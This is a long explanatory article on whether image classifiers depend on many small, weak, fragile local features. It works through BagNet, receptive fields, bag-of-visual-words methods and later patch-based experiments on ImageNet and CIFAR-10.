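# Do image classifiers rely on many small, fragile features? Evidence from models that see only small patches

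## What the question means: patches, features and fragility

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and names what it shows, such as "flamingo" or "typewriter keyboard". Since about 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Researchers at first thought these networks detected edges, combined the edges into parts, and combined the parts into the shape of a whole object.

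Brendel and Bethge (2019) cast doubt on that view in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. They built BagNet, a network that scores each small square patch of an image separately and averages the scores. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels in images of 224 by 224, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses 87.6% of the time. Each patch covers about 2% of the image, enough to show a beak or a few keys but rarely a whole bird or keyboard.

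Ordinary classifiers receive the whole picture at once, so BagNet's accuracy does not settle how they work. Brendel and Bethge suspect that they work similarly to BagNet. If so, that might also help explain why changes too faint for a person to notice can make them give the wrong name.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Most of the networks in this debate are convolutional, though another design, the transformer, has taken over much of computer vision since 2021. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), works through a small example. A filter 5 pixels wide and 5 high has 75 weights, 25 for each colour. The network lays the filter over one spot of the image, multiplies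 each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. The result measures how well that spot matches the filter's pattern. Sliding the filter across a 32 by 32 image gives a 28 by 28 map of these results, and six filters give six maps.

The network then sets the negative values to zero and hands the maps to the next layer, which filters them in the same way. Filters in the first layer often come to respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. From the last maps the network computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

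$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest logit. Only the differences between logits affect the prediction, so when the top two logits are close, a small change to either can change it.

Each number in one of these maps is the output of a unit, and the unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. With filters 3 pixels wide, a unit in the first layer has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. A unit in the second layer combines a 3×3 block of first-layer units, whose fields overlap, so its field is 5 pixels wide. After $L$ layers with filters of width $K$, the width is $1 + L(K-1)$. With 3-pixel filters, a network would need 112 layers to span a 224-pixel image.

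Real networks get there sooner by downsampling, for instance by moving a filter two positions at a time (a "stride" of two), so that each step in the later layers covers twice the distance in the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula, in which layer $l$ has filter width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

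Two layers of 3-pixel filters therefore have a receptive field of 5 pixels if the first has a stride of one, and 7 if it has a stride of two. The same formula gives a receptive field of 195 pixels for the final units of AlexNet, which won the main recognition contest in 2012. The figure is 212 for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. The final units of the two ResNets could in principle use the whole picture.

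The pixels in a unit's receptive field do not all influence it equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a unit's value changes when each pixel changes slightly. Pixels near the centre of the field have many paths to the unit and pixels at the edge have few, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. In the simplified networks for which they could prove this, the influential region widens only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field widens in proportion to the number of layers. Training enlarges the influential region, so the proof does not give its size in a trained network. A receptive field is therefore only an upper limit on what a unit uses. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches cannot combine information across a wider span before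 it averages over patches. For a ResNet the limit rules out almost nothing, so only experiments can show how much of the picture matters.

These networks are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs. The contest built on it used 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that each image has only one label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the image doesn't show which of them the label names. The organisers therefore let each program give five answers per image and counted it right if one of them matched the label. This measure is called top-5 accuracy, while top-1 accuracy counts only the answer with the highest score. Random guessing would score 0.5% on top-5 and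 0.1% on top-1.

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error at about 5%. Those figures do not prove that the winners recognised objects as people do. *Shortcuts* (2020), an essay in The Gradient by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Robert Geirhos and Claudio Michaelis, points out that the background or the surface texture is often enough to identify an ImageNet class, and that a network can use either without identifying the object.

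### Bags of features

The idea of classifying a picture from disconnected pieces is older than BagNet. It came from text analysis, where a program can represent a document by how often each dictionary word occurs, ignoring word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" then have the same representation. Word counts are still enough for many purposes, and can usually distinguish a recipe from a football report.

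*Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) describes how researchers applied this to images. A photograph has no ready-made words, so the program first has to make some. It describes small regions of many training images and groups similar descriptions into clusters, each of which becomes a "visual word". Given a new image, it matches each region's description to the nearest visual word, counts the matches for each word, and passes the list of counts to a classifier.

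The most popular local description, SIFT, divides a small region into a 4 by 4 grid and records in each cell how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions, giving 128 numbers. A large image-search system of the time might have had 100,000 visual words and extracted 5,000 descriptions per image, so at least 95% of the word counts for each image would be zero.

The basic method ignores where visual words appear in the image, so a face with the mouth above the eyes yields much the same counts as a normal one. Some designers restore a little of the layout by counting visual words separately in each quarter of the image, and then in quarters of those quarters.

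Brendel and Bethge put the best ImageNet result of this family at up to 75% top-5 accuracy, including refinements such as Fisher vectors, which record more about the local descriptions than plain counts do. The contest records collected by Russakovsky and colleagues support that figure. A team from Xerox won in 2011 with 74.2% top-5 accuracy. In 2012 the best system based on Fisher vectors reached 73.8%, while AlexNet scored 83.6%. That jump of nearly ten points seemed to show that AlexNet classified images in a different way. BagNet casts doubt on this interpretation because, like the older systems, it discards the layout of its patches, yet it scores well above them.

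### Small, weak and fragile

A feature is any measurable property of an image that a classifier can use as evidence for a class. The claim that classifiers rely on many small, fragile features has three parts. Features are small if each fits inside a patch. They are weak if each one alone predicts the class only slightly better than chance, so the classifier needs many of them. They are fragile, or "non-robust", if they predict the class on ordinary images but stop doing so after a small change to the pixels.

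None of these properties implies another. Suppose every photograph of one brand of van shows a bold logo on the door. The logo is small, but it is almost enough on its own to identify the class, and faint changes to the pixels won't hide it. *Shortcuts* describes a similar real case, in which a program for detecting pneumonia relied on a metal token visible in the X-rays. The token identified the hospital, and pneumonia rates differed between hospitals.

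A large, blurred outline of something tall and narrow is weak evidence. It may rule out half of the 1,000 classes, which improves a blind guess from one in 1,000 to one in 500. But it spans the picture and survives almost any small disturbance. Suppose instead that one photographer took all the pictures of a class with a camera that leaves a very faint stripe pattern across the whole frame. The pattern identifies the class on its own, but a change of one brightness level per pixel could erase it.

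The distinctions matter because evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the others. BagNet's accuracy shows that small features are enough to classify much of ImageNet. By itself, it doesn't show whether the classifications depend mostly on a few decisive patches or on hundreds of weak ones, or what happens when someone alters the pixels.

### Noise, perturbations and patches

"A small change to the pixels" can mean either random noise or an adversarial perturbation. Random noise changes pixels by chance, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. An adversarial perturbation may be just as faint, but someone computes it to make a particular network err, typically by working out how each pixel affects the network's output and shifting each one in the direction that makes an error more likely. A network can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail under an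 adversarial perturbation of the same size.

An adversarial patch is a conspicuous change to an image, as strong as the attacker likes but confined to a small region. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown and colleagues (2017) computed a patch that an attacker can print and place in a scene. They optimised it over many photographs, positions and transformations, so the attacker need not know the scene in advance. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier labels a banana as a toaster once the patch lies next to it.

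For perturbations spread over the whole image, researchers need a measure of size, and two are common. Write $\eta_i$ for the change to the $i$-th number in the image. The max norm is the largest change to any single number, and the Euclidean length combines all the changes:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\eta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \eta_i^2}$$

An attack under a size limit may use any perturbation whose norm is below a chosen value $\epsilon$. The max norm and the Euclidean length can rank the same two changes in opposite order. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, shifting all 150,528 numbers by one level has a max norm of 1 and a Euclidean length of about 388. Shifting a single number from 0 to 255 has a size of 255 by both measures. A claim that a network is robust therefore means little without the norm and the value of $\epsilon$.

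### Where researchers disagree

Brendel and Bethge think ordinary networks decide largely by summing local evidence. They write of "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities", and attribute the progress since the older bag-of-features systems mostly to better tuning of the same strategy. They therefore describe the features as small and individually weak. They are more cautious about failures, suggesting only that dependence on local detail might explain why networks trained on photographs do badly on cartoons, which lack the familiar fur and eyes. But a cartoon is a large change to an image, so explaining failures caused by tiny pixel changes needs a further argument. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014) had already offered a possible argument, that if a score is a weighted sum of very many inputs, a tiny change to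 each can add up to a large change in the total.

Other researchers accept that local features matter but hold that ordinary networks also use larger structure. Some evidence comes from the BagNet paper, which found that distant parts of an image interact more strongly in deeper networks than in VGG-16, and that masking small patches harms the deeper networks less. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut photographs into squares and shuffled them. A ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with a 3 by 3 grid and only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid. The second result is hard to interpret because the squares of the finer grid are only about 37 pixels wide. Their seams cut through nearly every 33-pixel window, so the shuffling may have damaged features of BagNet's size as well as larger structure. Hardly anyone denies that both kinds of feature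 play some part, so the dispute is about how much each contributes.

The features may also be small and weak without being the cause of the fragility. The argument from weighted sums assumes that a network responds almost linearly to small changes, so that doubling the change roughly doubles the effect. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of that assumption, in which the network's output was markedly non-linear even close to the original image, and more so in adversarial directions than in random ones. This is a serious problem for the linear explanation as originally stated. It is less of a problem for the idea that networks add up evidence from patches, because BagNet's sum is linear only across patches, and each patch's score comes from a deep, non-linear network. Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis argue more broadly that adversarial examples are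 one more result of training that rewards any rule that works on the standard test images. Such a rule can rely on something as large as the background, so a network could ignore small features entirely and still be easy to fool.

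## Networks that classify from small patches alone

BagNet cannot use the arrangement of its patches because its design does not record it. The design is simple enough that we can follow the calculation number by number and see what "adding up local evidence" means.

### From patches to a prediction

Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters. A 1 by 1 filter combines the numbers that the different maps hold at one position and ignores the neighbouring positions, so the network keeps its depth while its receptive field stays small. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses BagNet-33 as one half of a system for diagnosing a muscle disease, describes where 3 by 3 filters remain: one near the input, and one at the start of each of the network's four stages. The network downsamples along the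 way, so these five layers work in steps of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels. The formula of Araujo, Norris and Sim then gives the receptive field:

$$r = 1 + 2\,(1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 33$$

Replacing the last of the five 3 by 3 filters with a 1 by 1 filter reduces the patch width from 33 pixels to 17, and replacing the last two reduces it to 9. Brendel and Bethge tested all three sizes.

Brendel and Bethge explain on their code page that the network takes the whole image as input, and that its small receptive field makes this equivalent to splitting the image into patches. Each position in the last layer holds 2,048 numbers that describe one patch. In BagNet-33, neighbouring patches lie 8 pixels apart, so a 224-pixel image yields a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. These overlap, and a pixel near the centre belongs to about 17 of them.

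A linear classifier turns each description into class scores. For each class, it computes a weighted sum of the description's 2,048 numbers and adds a constant, as a filter does. The 576 scores for one class, laid out by position, form a heatmap of where the evidence for that class lies. BagNet produces 1,000 heatmaps, averages each one to get the logit for its class, and applies the softmax.

Averaging and classifying can be swapped without changing the result. Write $h_i$ for the description of patch $i$, $N$ for the number of patches, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ for the weights and the constant of class $c$. Then

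$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_c\cdot h_i+b_c\right)\;=\;w_c\cdot\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i\right)+b_c$$

The left side scores every patch and averages the scores. The right side averages the descriptions and scores that average. The two sides are equal because scoring and averaging only multiply by fixed numbers and add. An ordinary ResNet-50 computes the right side, so its final steps are the same as BagNet's. But each description depends on only one patch in BagNet, whereas in ResNet-50 it can depend on the whole picture. A heatmap from BagNet therefore shows which pixels supplied the evidence, unlike one from ResNet-50.

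A toy example has four patches from a photograph of a typewriter and two classes, "typewriter" and "handheld computer". Each patch is described by two numbers, one for how key-like it is and one for how much it looks like machined metal. The score for "typewriter" is the key number plus the metal number, and the score for "handheld computer" is twice the key number minus the metal number.

| Patch | Keys | Metal | Typewriter | Handheld computer |
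|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of keys | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Roller | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Casing with a lever | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Ribbon spool | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 1.75 |

Averaging the last two columns gives logits of 3.5 and 1.75. Classifying the average description gives the same logits, because 1.75 + 1.75 = 3.5 and 2 × 1.75 − 1.75 = 1.75. The softmax turns them into 85% for the typewriter and 15% for the handheld computer. The softmax has to come after the averaging. Applying it to each patch and then averaging the probabilities would give the typewriter only 70%, because a patch's probability cannot exceed 100% however strong its evidence is.

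The average does not depend on whether the pieces form an object. In Brendel and Bethge's example, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a model stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

### Accuracy by patch size

BagNet reaches 80.5% top-5 accuracy with 17-pixel patches and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. Brendel and Bethge describe the 17-pixel result as level with AlexNet, by which they mean a single network. AlexNet's 83.6% in the 2012 contest came from averaging several networks. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which Brendel and Bethge co-wrote, reports top-5 accuracies of 70.0% for BagNet-9, 80.3% for BagNet-17, 86.4% for BagNet-33 and 92.9% for ResNet-50.

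BagNet-9's accuracy is perhaps the most surprising. A 9-by-9-pixel patch covers about a sixth of one percent of the image, too little for a person to recognise much, yet the network comes within about five points of the best of the older bag-of-features systems. Widening the patch from 9 to 17 pixels adds about ten points, and widening it from 17 to 33, which nearly quadruples its area, adds another six.

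The gap between BagNets and ResNet-50 looks larger on other measures. BagNet-33 has a top-5 error rate of 13.6%, nearly twice ResNet-50's 7.1%. *PatchGuard* (2020), which uses BagNet to defend against adversarial patches, reports top-1 accuracy of 56.5% for BagNet-17 and 76.1% for ResNet-50. That gap is almost 20 points, while the top-5 gap between the same two networks is under 13. A plausible explanation is that small patches often narrow the answer down to a few similar classes but don't contain enough information to identify the right one.

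BagNet is also slow for its size. It classifies about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because it downsamples less and so has larger feature maps to process. Its heatmaps are the main practical reason to use it, since other networks are faster and more accurate.

### The patches that carry the evidence

Brendel and Bethge drew heatmaps of the evidence in ten randomly chosen test images. Most of it lay on or around the objects, such as along the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin or at the eyes and legs of animals. The forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that classifies from small patches could have identified the deer by the trees.

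For each class, they then searched all the validation images for the highest-scoring patches. For the tench, a large fish, many of the top patches show fingers against a greenish background. Anglers hold the fish up for the camera, so the hand is a good predictor of the label. The top patches for book jackets show lettering, those for flamingos show beaks, and those for "groom" show where a suit collar meets the neck.

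The same search also found high-scoring patches in images of other classes, and these explain many of BagNet's errors. Lettering also appears on T-shirts and websites, storks have similar beaks, and typewriter keys often count as evidence for a handheld computer. Some mistakes look reasonable when only the patch is visible. In a photograph labelled "cleaver", the rounded green edges of sliced cucumber pushed BagNet towards "Granny Smith", and the lettering in a photograph labelled "miniskirt" pushed it towards "book jacket". VGG-16, an ordinary network, also misclassified these images.

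Larger patches remove some of these confusions and introduce others. Yang, An and colleagues (2020), in *Localizing Interpretable Multi-scale informative Patches Derived from Media Classification Task*, built a related network with three branches, which use patches 63, 95 and 111 pixels wide. The network still confused book jackets, T-shirts and street signs because of their lettering. The 63-pixel branch mistook a typewriter for a computer keyboard because it scored the keys without the rest of the machine. The 111-pixel branch mistook a custard apple for a cabbage because of its outline and colour, despite the difference in surface.

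A search for the highest-scoring patches selects the strongest evidence for each class, so it can't show how much a typical decision depends on such patches.

Brendel and Bethge suggested using the heatmaps in medical imaging. Two systems from 2025 follow that idea, but neither relies on patches alone, so their accuracy is not evidence of how well small patches work by themselves. The muscle-disease system pairs BagNet-33 with a second branch that processes the whole image. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) puts a transformer on top of BagNet to combine evidence from distant parts of a retinal photograph, and still produces a heatmap for each disease grade.

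### How many patches matter

Brendel and Bethge's account of image classifiers depends on local features being numerous and individually weak, as well as small. Their most direct evidence on this point is a test of BagNet-33's heatmaps. They set every patch score above a chosen threshold to 1 and every score below it to 0, then classified the images from these binary scores. The logit for a class is then the share of patches above the threshold. In the toy example, a threshold of 2.5 gives the typewriter three patches out of four and the handheld computer one. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 3 to 4 points.

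This is evidence that BagNet's answers do not usually come from one patch with a very large score. If they did, cutting that score to 1 would leave the patch with one vote out of 576, and accuracy should fall sharply. Brendel and Bethge conclude that the size of the scores is not decisive, which seems right.

Even if a network classifies images by counting the patches that clear a threshold, those patches may be few and strong. If the threshold is high, only a handful of patches might count for each class, and each would be strong evidence almost by definition. Patches also overlap, which makes it harder to count distinct features. A beak near the middle of the picture can lie in a dozen or more patches, so a dozen votes may all come from one beak. To settle the matter, one would need to know how many patches clear the threshold in a typical image and how often a single patch gets the class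 right by itself.

*PatchGuard* reports how BagNet-17's accuracy changes when a square block of its patch scores is deleted. The test images came from ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. BagNet-17 produces a 26 by 26 grid of scores for each image, and the researchers deleted an 8 by 8 block, nearly a tenth of the scores, at every possible position. Average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.7%. The network misclassified 4.1% of images with nothing deleted, and 8.5% for at least one position of the block. So for most images no single region was indispensable, as one would expect if the evidence is spread out.

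A second experiment points the other way. The researchers set negative scores to zero, which made almost no difference, and then capped the positive scores at ever lower values:

| Network | No clipping | Cap at 50 | Cap at 15 | Cap at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 97.2% | 97.0% | 95.8% | 94.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 95.9% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
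| BagNet-9 | 92.5% | 91.4% | 85.4% | 73.8% |

The cap on scores lowers accuracy more when patches are smaller. *PatchGuard* explains that few small patches contain evidence for the right class, so those few need very large scores to outweigh the rest. Replacing each patch's scores with a single vote for its highest-scoring class also lowered accuracy, from 95.2% to 85.7% in the paper's defended version of BagNet-17.

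This result is consistent with the thresholding test, in which the size of the scores hardly mattered, because a cap and a threshold discard different information. A cap at 5 treats a patch that scores 5 and a patch that scores 50 alike, so mediocre patches gain influence. A well-chosen threshold separates those two patches and ignores only how far each score lies above or below it. Both results fit a network that relies on a minority of high-scoring patches, usually in more than one part of the image, which would mean fewer and stronger features than Brendel and Bethge describe. This conclusion is tentative because ten easy classes are a poor guide to 1,000 classes that include more than a hundred breeds of dog.

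Yang and colleagues used a network that selected an average of two to six patches per image, depending on patch size, and passed them to a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on such patches. The ResNet classified each patch separately and added up the probabilities. It reached 71.1% top-1 accuracy, compared with 72.6% for whole images. But two patches of 111 pixels cover about half the picture, as do six of 63 pixels. The result therefore shows that a classifier can do without about half of a typical ImageNet photograph, and is only weak evidence about small features. *Saccader* (2019) uses a 77-pixel BagNet to classify images from a short series of glimpses. It also reports that an ordinary ResNet loses much of its accuracy when the chosen regions are hidden.

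### Deciding from the single best patch

A network can also take the highest patch score instead of the average. If $S_p^c$ is the score of patch $p$ for class $c$, the predicted class is

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \, \max_p \, S_p^c$$

In the toy example, this rule picks "handheld computer" because the close-up of the keys scores 7 for that class and no patch scores more than 5 for "typewriter". The correct class is "typewriter", which scores higher than "handheld computer" on the other three patches.

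Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, looked for the smallest patch that identifies an image. They trained 16 networks of this kind on grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with a different patch width from 32 pixels down to 2. With 12-pixel patches, about 14% of the image area, accuracy reached 50% in each of the ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. These patches are much larger relative to the image than BagNet's, since 12 pixels out of 32 correspond to 84 out of 224.

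They also chose ten dissimilar classes, after a first attempt with the usual ten had failed. Cars and trucks have similar wheels, and with small patches the network tended to assign wheels to one of the two classes and stop predicting the other. An averaging network can in principle use weaker evidence from elsewhere in the image to decide between the two, but taking the maximum discards that evidence.

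As the patch shrank, the network's confidence in the right class dropped by more than 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) within a single two-pixel reduction in width for 3,492 of the 5,000 test images. That looks more like losing one decisive detail than losing a little of many weak ones. The size at which this happened varied widely between images, even within a class. For some classes, a wheel, an eye or some foliage was enough, while birds and cats required larger structure. However, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum trained their networks to find one decisive patch, so the networks' dependence on one is not very surprising. The experiment shows that many small images contain such a patch, but not whether a network that averages over patches would rely on it.

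Whether averaging or taking the maximum works better depends on the task. A pathologist's slide of tissue can contain thousands of patches, and cancer in one of them makes the whole slide positive. That patch would have almost no effect on a plain average. *Libra-MIL* (2025), which classifies such slides, includes a baseline that takes the maximum of each number in the patch descriptions across all patches, on the assumption that one positive patch is enough to decide the label.

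A common compromise is a weighted sum, in which the network learns how much weight to give each patch. *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization* (2026) reports that this method reaches an AUC of about 0.95 on Camelyon16, a standard set of lymph-node slides, using patch descriptions from a large network already trained on pathology images. This means that a randomly chosen slide with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one about 95% of the time. Bags of patches therefore remain in serious use where the decisive evidence is local. However, the decisive patches here are strong evidence, and the method works because it can ignore most of the others.

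### A dictionary of raw patches

BagNet uses a deep network to describe its small patches, and part of its accuracy must come from those descriptions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) investigated how accurately images can be classified from patches without learned descriptions. Their method resembles the visual words of the 2000s, except that the words are raw pieces of training images.

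They first draw patches of 6 by 6 pixels at random from the training set. These patches form a dictionary, to which they add the negative of each patch so that a reversal of contrast matters less. Before comparing patches they "whiten" them: they subtract the average patch and rescale the rest so that all the ways in which patches vary carry roughly equal weight. Nearby pixels usually have similar colours, and without this step the comparison would mostly reflect broad differences in brightness. With $\mu$ for the average patch, $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how pixels vary together, and $\lambda$ for a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, a patch $p$ becomes

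$$(\lambda I + \Sigma)^{-1/2}(p-\mu)$$

The method compares each patch of a new image with every entry in the dictionary, writing a 1 for the nearest 40% of entries and a 0 for the rest. The resulting list records roughly what the patch resembles. The method adds up these lists within overlapping regions of the image and passes the totals to a linear classifier, which is the only part trained on labels.

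On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes, the method reached 86.7% accuracy with a dictionary of 60,000 patches. Adding one layer to the classifier raised this to 88.5%, compared with 89.1% for a version of AlexNet.

When the researchers filled the dictionary with random noise instead of real patches, accuracy dropped by 8.1 points. Training a 2,048-entry dictionary did not improve accuracy over randomly sampling real patches. The useful information seems to be what real patches look like, and a random sample captures it well enough for this task.

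ImageNet was much harder. To save computation, Thiry and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and used 2,048 dictionary patches. Top-5 accuracy was 54.3%, or 62.1% with the additional classifier layer. Doubling the width of both the images and the patches raised the simpler version's accuracy to 57.4%. These figures are well above the 44.7% reached by the best earlier method without learned features, but well below BagNet's.

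Thiry and colleagues compare their 62.1% with the 70.0% of BagNet-9, whose patches have a similar width in pixels. That comparison unfairly favors their method in one respect, because they shrink the images. Six pixels out of 64 span as much of the scene as 21 pixels out of 224, so BagNet-17, at about 80%, is the closer match by coverage. But a shrunken patch has lost its fine detail and contains fewer pixels than even a BagNet-9 patch. With either comparison, learned descriptions account for a substantial part of BagNet's accuracy.

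The method also keeps some information about where each patch is. Its classifier has separate weights for different regions, so the same patch can count for a class near the top of the picture and against it near the bottom. The results therefore support the claim that small patches are informative, but they do not show that a classifier can ignore how the patches are arranged.

### Whether the accuracy gap has narrowed

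BagNet learned from labelled images, but patch-based training also works without labels. In *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Bardes and colleagues (2022) trained a network to give similar descriptions to patches from the same image and dissimilar ones to patches from different images. They then averaged each image's patch descriptions and used the labels only to train a linear classifier on these averages. With 32-pixel patches, the classifier reached 62% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Their best patch-trained version reached 67.9%, compared with 73.2% for the same method trained on crops of many sizes. They suspect that better tuning, which they did not attempt, would reduce this difference.

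On smaller datasets the gap nearly vanished. With 14-pixel patches of CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images, one variant scored 91.2%, slightly above the 90.7% of its conventional counterpart. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of patches on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, using patches of 100 by 100 pixels. A single random patch gave 46.1% accuracy, 16 patches gave 76.8% and 48 gave 76.9%. Accuracy could rise this way because many modest pieces of evidence add up. It would also rise this way if a few strong patches largely determined the result, because a random patch often misses the object and drawing 16 makes it far more likely that at least one is decisive.

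The best evidence on BagNet itself comes from Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, who retrained it with a more modern recipe. They also restricted a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into 16-pixel squares and normally lets all of them exchange information. In the restricted versions, only squares within the same small block or strip could do so. All the figures are top-1 accuracy on ImageNet:

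| Network | Region behind each description | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 67.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 73.0% |
| BagNet-45 | 45 × 45 | 74.7% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 80.1% |
| Restricted transformer | 32 × 32 | 72.7% |
| Restricted transformer | strip of 224 × 16 | 77.4% |
| Restricted transformer | strip of 224 × 32 | 79.4% |
| Ordinary transformer | whole image | 83.7% |

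BagNet-17 trailed ResNet-50 by almost 20 points in *PatchGuard* but trails it by about 13 here, because the new training recipe helped BagNet-17 more than ResNet-50. The retrained BagNet-33 scores within about three points of ResNet-50's 2018 result. Some of the original gap therefore came from how the networks were trained rather than from what the patches contain.

The rest of the gap has been harder to close. Widening the patches from 33 to 45 pixels nearly doubles their area but adds less than two points of accuracy, and BagNet remains more than five points behind. The transformer loses 11 points when Xiang and colleagues confine it to 32-pixel blocks, even though it started from weights learned on whole images. It recovers most of that loss when given narrow strips that run the full length of the image, which can span an object from one side to the other.

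## The case that ordinary networks also add up many weak local features

BagNet's accuracy shows that small patches contain enough evidence to classify most ImageNet images. Brendel and Bethge also argue that networks that see the whole image rely largely on the same evidence and combine it in much the same way. They reason that training does little to push a network to learn anything beyond local features, and they report five comparisons in which ordinary networks behave somewhat like a model that adds up evidence from patches.

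### Why a network might stop at local features

Training rewards a network for the right answer, regardless of the evidence it used. If fur and eyes are enough to identify a cat, learning how the parts of a cat fit together brings almost no further reward. Robert Geirhos, who worked with Brendel and Bethge on texture, made the same point in The Register's *Object-recognition AI* (2019). If detecting textures solves a dataset, he asked, "why bother checking whether the shape matches, too?" In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who took no part in the research, agreed that networks can combine local features into larger patterns, but said that training on standard images doesn't automatically make them do it.

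*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a mechanism that could produce this. Take a network that decides between two classes, and let $m$ be its score in favour of the right answer on one training image. The usual loss for that image, and the strength with which the image pushes on the weights, are

$$\text{loss}=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{push}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

When the network is undecided, $m$ is 0 and the second expression equals 0.5. At $m=5$ it is about 0.007. So once local features have made the network this confident about an image, that image affects the weights about 75 times less than when the network was undecided, and it does almost nothing to help the network learn new features.

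The paper demonstrates the effect with points in a plane and a network of 500 hidden units. The network used only the horizontal coordinate when a narrow gap along it separated the two classes. Shifting the points slightly closed the gap, and the network then used both coordinates. The paper also proves that a stronger feature can suppress a weaker one, but the proof covers only two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights.

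This argument from sufficiency makes it likely that networks rely mostly on local features, but not that they rely only on them. Local features don't quite suffice, since BagNet-33 misses the right label in more than 12% of test images even with five guesses. If patches fail on a similar share of the training images, those images keep changing the weights, and a network that can use larger structure can reduce its loss by doing so. The argument also assumes that networks learn local features first. Gradient starvation favours whatever the network learns early, which could be an outline or a background.

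### Similar scores and similar errors

In the simplest of the five comparisons, Brendel and Bethge computed the Pearson correlation between each BagNet's logits and those of VGG-16. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of logits rise together in an exact straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship. They found correlations of 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. At 0.88, a straight line fitted to BagNet-33's logits accounts for about 77% of the variation in VGG-16's.

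Some of the 0.88 correlation between the BagNet's scores and VGG-16's is expected, because any two classifiers that are usually right must give high scores to many of the same classes. They will also tend to agree on the runners-up, since a photograph of one breed of terrier is some evidence for other terrier breeds, however a network recognises it. Correlation and accuracy both rise with patch size, so the correlation may mostly reflect how accurate the BagNet is. It would help to compare 0.88 with the correlation between VGG-16 and a network that is as accurate as the BagNet but has been shown to use outlines. Brendel and Bethge call the number only "a first hint", because it does not show how either network reached its scores.

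A comparison of errors has a similar weakness. Brendel and Bethge plotted BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes against that of several ordinary networks. They also plotted VGG-11 against VGG-16 to show how closely two similar designs agree. Classes that were hard for one network were generally hard for the others. But some classes are hard for almost any classifier, because they closely resemble other classes or because their photographs show several objects but have only one label.

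Errors on individual images would be more informative, especially if two networks gave the same wrong answer more often than expected from their accuracies. BagNet-33 and VGG-16 both misclassified the cleaver and miniskirt images described earlier, but Brendel and Bethge selected those images because both networks got them wrong, so they don't show how common shared mistakes are.

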